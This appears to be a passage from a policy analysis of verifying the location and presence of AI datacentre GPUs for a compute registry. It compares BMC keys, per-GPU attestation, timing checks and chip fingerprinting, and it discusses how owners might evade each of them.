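An honest BMC could detect the long connection because it has a clock beside the GPUs. *SAGE* (2022), a method for checking the software on a GPU, relies on similar timing. The GPU computes a checksum while a verifier on the same host measures how long it takes. A faster GPU elsewhere might finish the calculation sooner, but its answer would also have to cross a network. *SAGE* sets the number of checksum rounds so that the verifier can detect a delay smaller than the network's. If a BMC could detect 0.1 milliseconds of extra delay, it could show that the GPU is within about 10 km, without a landmark nearby.

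The registry would then rely on the BMC to time the GPUs' answers. A compromised BMC could sign a statement that the GPUs had answered promptly when they had taken 50 milliseconds. *SAGE* trusts a sealed verifier program and treats the rest of the host as hostile, but a BMC's firmware usually has no equivalent.

Pairing would also make a registry take more on trust from suppliers. Census Labs, a security company, examined combined attestation of Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs on Google's cloud. The basic procedures worked, but the company found firmware trust anchors that outsiders can't verify and signing arrangements that concentrate trust in the vendors.

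The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What an honest BMC adds | What a compromised BMC can fake | What a missing GPU looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC signs a list | A current list of serial numbers | The whole list | A missing number, or a complete list if the BMC is compromised |
| Factory signs a list | A current inventory to compare with the factory's | The current inventory | A mismatch, or a perfect match if the BMC is compromised |
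| Each GPU signs | A route to the GPUs that doesn't need the host | No signatures, though it can block or relay them | No signature, or a late one if the owner relays the challenge |
| BMC and GPUs pair and both sign | Timing of the GPUs from inside the server | The BMC's signature and its timing | A failed pairing, or a normal answer if the BMC is compromised and the GPU answers over a relay |

Building the identity key into the same hardware as the GPUs can bind it to them more tightly than pairing does. On the GB200, each CPU shares a module with two GPUs, so an identity key in a chip on that module would move with them. A key inside the GPU is better still, because nobody can move the GPU without moving the key.

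### Identifying a GPU without a stored key

An attacker with physical access might still copy a key from inside a GPU, using laboratory tools such as focused ion beams. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that NVIDIA did not design its protection for GPU keys to resist advanced physical attacks. They propose recognising a chip by small manufacturing differences, which can't be transferred to another device.

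Their test makes the GPU's processing blocks race each other. In each round, one thread in every block waits briefly and then adds one to a shared counter. The value it reads shows when it reached the counter relative to the other threads. This order differs slightly from chip to chip, and the results of many rounds form a fingerprint. A seed chosen by the verifier determines which threads take part and how long they wait. A new seed gives a different fingerprint, so an owner can't replay an old answer.

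They ran the test on 24 rented H200 GPUs, ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight of every ten runs served as the record, and the other two as later checks. The closest match in the record came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, it was right every time, and the 95% confidence interval had a lower bound of 98.5%.

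These results come from a small sample. If the single-run accuracy held for 8,000 GPUs, each round of checks would misidentify about 96 honest ones. With paired runs, the confidence interval for that number is 0 to 120. Tee and Happel expect that telling more GPUs apart would require more fingerprints of each one.

Registration would also take time, because the registry can use only seeds it has already run on the chip. Using a fresh seed every day for five years would require 1,825 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, registration would take almost 12 hours per GPU.

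The test takes 2.9 seconds to run, which causes the same problem as slow attestation. An owner who made it 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel raise this objection themselves. They also leave open whether fingerprints stay the same after shipping, restarts and temperature changes, and whether an adversary could simulate a chip quickly enough to pass the test without it.

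Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, combine a different fingerprint with a location check so that customers who rent GPUs can check the provider's claims. Their program measures how long each processing block takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. The pattern hardly changed on an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours. It also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but these are different models. A registry would need to distinguish GPUs of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that such methods can do this.

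They used 169 measuring stations on the public internet to check location, which placed a B200 server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. They argue that the fingerprint prevents relays, because a GPU at an approved site would not reproduce the fingerprint of the GPU on record. That is correct if the owner forwards the challenge to a different GPU, but in a transplant the GPU on record is the one abroad, so its fingerprint matches.

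The location check doesn't detect the transplant either. The stations timed replies from the server's network port, while a fingerprint takes about 2.5 seconds to collect. The certificate links the two results with a hash, but that doesn't prove they came from the same machine. Fingerprinting could eventually replace the GPU's key as proof of identity, but proving where the GPU is would still depend on timing.

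### What a BMC key still adds

If every GPU signed for itself quickly enough, a registry wouldn't need BMC keys. It might still use the BMC to carry messages, but the BMC doesn't need an identity key for that. The reason to give the BMC a key is so that it can report what GPUs can't.

The BMC is most useful when the GPUs are off, because it can still answer. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 servers are switched off on a given day, for repairs or for lack of customers. The registry would miss 400 GPU signatures. Answers from the 50 BMCs would show that they were still plugged in at the site, so the owner had probably not shipped the servers whole. They would not show that the GPU boards were still inside. The registry could accept a BMC's answer in place of the GPUs' for a limited time, such as a week, and then require the GPUs to sign. A buyer abroad would get little use from GPUs that had to return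 every week.

A BMC could also answer slightly sooner after delivery than the GPUs, since it needs neither a running host nor an operating system.

A BMC's inventory could save an honest operator and the registry some work, because it records which GPUs share a server and which have reported faults. The registry could use these records to match a silent GPU to a repair. The inventory also helps find GPUs that have never signed, although the registry would still have to test them.

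Tamper alerts are a more doubtful benefit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for governing AI should make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards do for nuclear material, but doesn't have to make it impossible. A switch that records when someone opens a server's case fits that standard. But the record would reach the registry through the BMC, and compromised firmware could omit it.

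How useful these contributions are depends on the owner. IAPS distinguishes owners who strongly want to avoid discovery but spend little on evasion, those who spend substantial sums to stay hidden, and those who don't mind discovery. It considers basic measures sufficient for the first group. A signed list from a BMC would probably deter such an owner and would catch careless record-keeping. The scheme alleged in the Supermicro case, with thousands of replica servers, fits the second group, and an owner in that group could afford to compromise a BMC.

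To get this limited evidence, a registry would have to handle every server maker's certificates and, if it timed the BMCs directly, reach isolated management networks. Inspectors might also treat a valid BMC signature as a reason to skip testing the GPUs.

A factory identity is a reasonable secondary signal where makers already install one, as HPE does in iLO and Dell does in iDRAC, but the benefits are too small to justify building a new identity scheme around the BMC. A registry could investigate when a BMC does not respond or its inventory changes, but it should count a GPU as present only after that GPU has answered a timed challenge or an inspector has tested it.
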